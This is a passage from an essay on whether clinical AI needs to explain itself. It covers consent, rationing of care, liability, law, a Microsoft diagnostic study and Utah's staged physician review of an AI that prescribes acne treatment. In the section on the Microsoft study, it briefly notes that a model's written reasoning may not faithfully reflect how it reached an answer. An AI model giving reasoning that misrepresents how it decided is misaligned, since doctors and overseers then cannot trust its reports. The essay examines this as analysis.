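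This can work for factors that a fact sheet can list, such as age or kidney disease. It works less well for unusual combinations, or for a flaw that nobody has thought to describe. Explanations of individual predictions might help there, but doctors would have to read them even when they agree with the model, and someone would have to collect the doctors' reports. A doctor who sees an odd factor twice in a year may ignore it, while an auditor who reviews 10,000 explanations together could see a pattern. Ghassemi recommends a similar use of explanations.

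### Consent, fairness and responsibility

Explanation would still matter even if everyone trusted black boxes, because patients have to consent to treatment and the people who make decisions about them have to answer for those decisions. Mattioli and Pelillo report that Christian Herzog criticised London on these grounds, arguing that trust must involve justification and accountability as well as accuracy.

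Blackman and Veerapen argue that informed consent doesn't require an explainable model, because consent has always depended on understanding a treatment's risks and benefits, not on knowing how it works. Doctors also treat patients after a diagnosis of exclusion, which they reach by ruling out everything else. A doctor who uses a model alongside other evidence can explain the diagnosis from that evidence. Blackman and Veerapen say that a doctor who has only the model couldn't assess its explanation anyway.

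Even a doctor with no independent view of a diagnosis could notice that the model had used another patient's blood test. The patient could notice too, and may be the only person in the room who knows that an item in the record is wrong. This is a reason to show patients the information a model used, but they can check that information without being told how the model weighed it.

Patients may also need to know what outcome a model is designed to favor. Durán and Jongsma discuss the worry that an AI could rank treatments by expected survival when a patient cares more about avoiding suffering. They reply that the harm would come from a lack of choice, not from opacity, and that the AI should offer several suitable treatments. That helps only if someone also tells the patient how the AI ranked them. Without a short explanation such as "This list puts the longest survival first," she may assume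 the first treatment is the best for her.

The demand for reasons is strongest when a hospital uses a model to ration care. A patient who loses an intensive care bed because of a low score can reasonably object even if the model is accurate on average. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a person can make the final decision and hear an appeal. But if that person nearly always follows the score, the patient can't appeal effectively without knowing what lowered it. Most of the English jurors preferred an accurate, unexplained system for matching kidneys. Their preference is relevant to what the public would accept, but it doesn't settle what a hospital owes a patient who goes without care.

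Doctors have their own reason to want explanations, because they may have to defend a decision in court. Blackman and Veerapen argue that courts should ask whether the doctor decided reasonably, given all the evidence, and that good decisions sometimes turn out badly. They compare black boxes to clinical guidelines, because about half of guideline recommendations rest only on expert opinion and doctors can depart from them. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a guideline usually states which patients it covers, so a doctor can say why this patient is an exception. A doctor who overrules a model's score of 71 can point to the patient's condition but can't say what the model got wrong. If a court wants to know whether a model was defective, experts will probably need its training data and test results more than an explanation of one prediction.

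Current law requires less explanation than this debate might suggest. In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, but only if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that doesn't meet this condition is regulated as a device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require evidence that it is safe and effective, so testing can in effect take the place of explanation. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, though the European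 Commission had proposed in 2025 to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems. EU data protection law also requires meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but Blackman and Veerapen note that the explicit right to an explanation of an individual decision appears only in a non-binding part of the text.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that nobody has shown that explanation is necessary when a clinician makes the decision and has other evidence. But they find a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own.

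### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A study published in *Science* in October 2026 seems to show that insisting on explanation could now mean giving up more accuracy. A Microsoft system called MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

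Hospitals normally send patients with the hardest cases to specialists, who are a better alternative to an unexplained system than a generalist working alone. If a generalist were the only alternative, refusing the system would mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 of these cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

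More importantly, the study compared an AI with doctors, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an AI loses by explaining itself. Measuring that would require comparing an AI that explains itself with one that doesn't. For this system, the loss could be small. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, describes how one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check the reasoning for contradictions. The system produces these arguments to reach its diagnosis, so showing them to a doctor should reduce its accuracy little or not at all.

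One of the cases was a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with the patient's stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, suspected scurvy, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it. A doctor would find that reasoning helpful, but the faithfulness tests described earlier give reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning always reflects how it reached its answer. That doubt hardly matters here, because the blood test gives the doctor independent evidence. If a model forecasts that a patient will die within six months, there is no comparable test to check the forecast before the family has to decide.

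High accuracy also makes it harder for a doctor's review to help. Of 100 hard cases, the system gets 83 right and 17 wrong. Suppose a doctor who reads its reasoning corrects half of the wrong diagnoses, a gain of 8.5 correct diagnoses. Rejecting just over 10% of the right ones would cancel that gain. Even if every rejected wrong diagnosis led to the right one, the doctor would have to reject wrong diagnoses at about five times the rate of right ones (83/17 ≈ 4.9) to break even. That would be hard for physicians who solve 36% of such cases themselves. An explanation that makes right and wrong answers equally convincing would not help them do it, but suggesting a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong probably would.

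### Checking closely at first and less closely later

Utah is trying a different substitute for explanation, which is to check an AI's decisions closely at first and less closely later. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

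A physician who checks n patients and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the AI's error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 100 patients without an error, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could be about 0.6%, or 60 patients in every 10,000. A weekly sample would also be slow to reveal a rare error. If the AI made one mistake in 500 prescriptions and the physician checked 50 a week, a mistake would turn up about once every ten weeks.

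For acne creams, those limits seem acceptable. Most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a few weeks on the wrong treatment, and patients can usually see whether their skin is improving. Requiring a faithful explanation of each choice would add little protection and could delay treatment for people who have trouble seeing a doctor. It would be reckless to use the same schedule for deciding which pneumonia patients to send home, because an error rate of 3% could mean deaths. A state that wanted to use it for riskier drugs would need many more patients at each stage and a decision in advance about how many errors should bring back full review.

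Such a scheme would also resemble the use that worries Blackman and Veerapen, because after the first 100 patients the AI could prescribe before any doctor had looked at the case. Later patients would have no visit at which to ask a doctor why they got this cream. They would need to know what condition the AI identified, what information it used, when the treatment should start to work, and whom to contact if it doesn't. The company running the AI could tell them all of this without explaining how the model arrived at the prescription.
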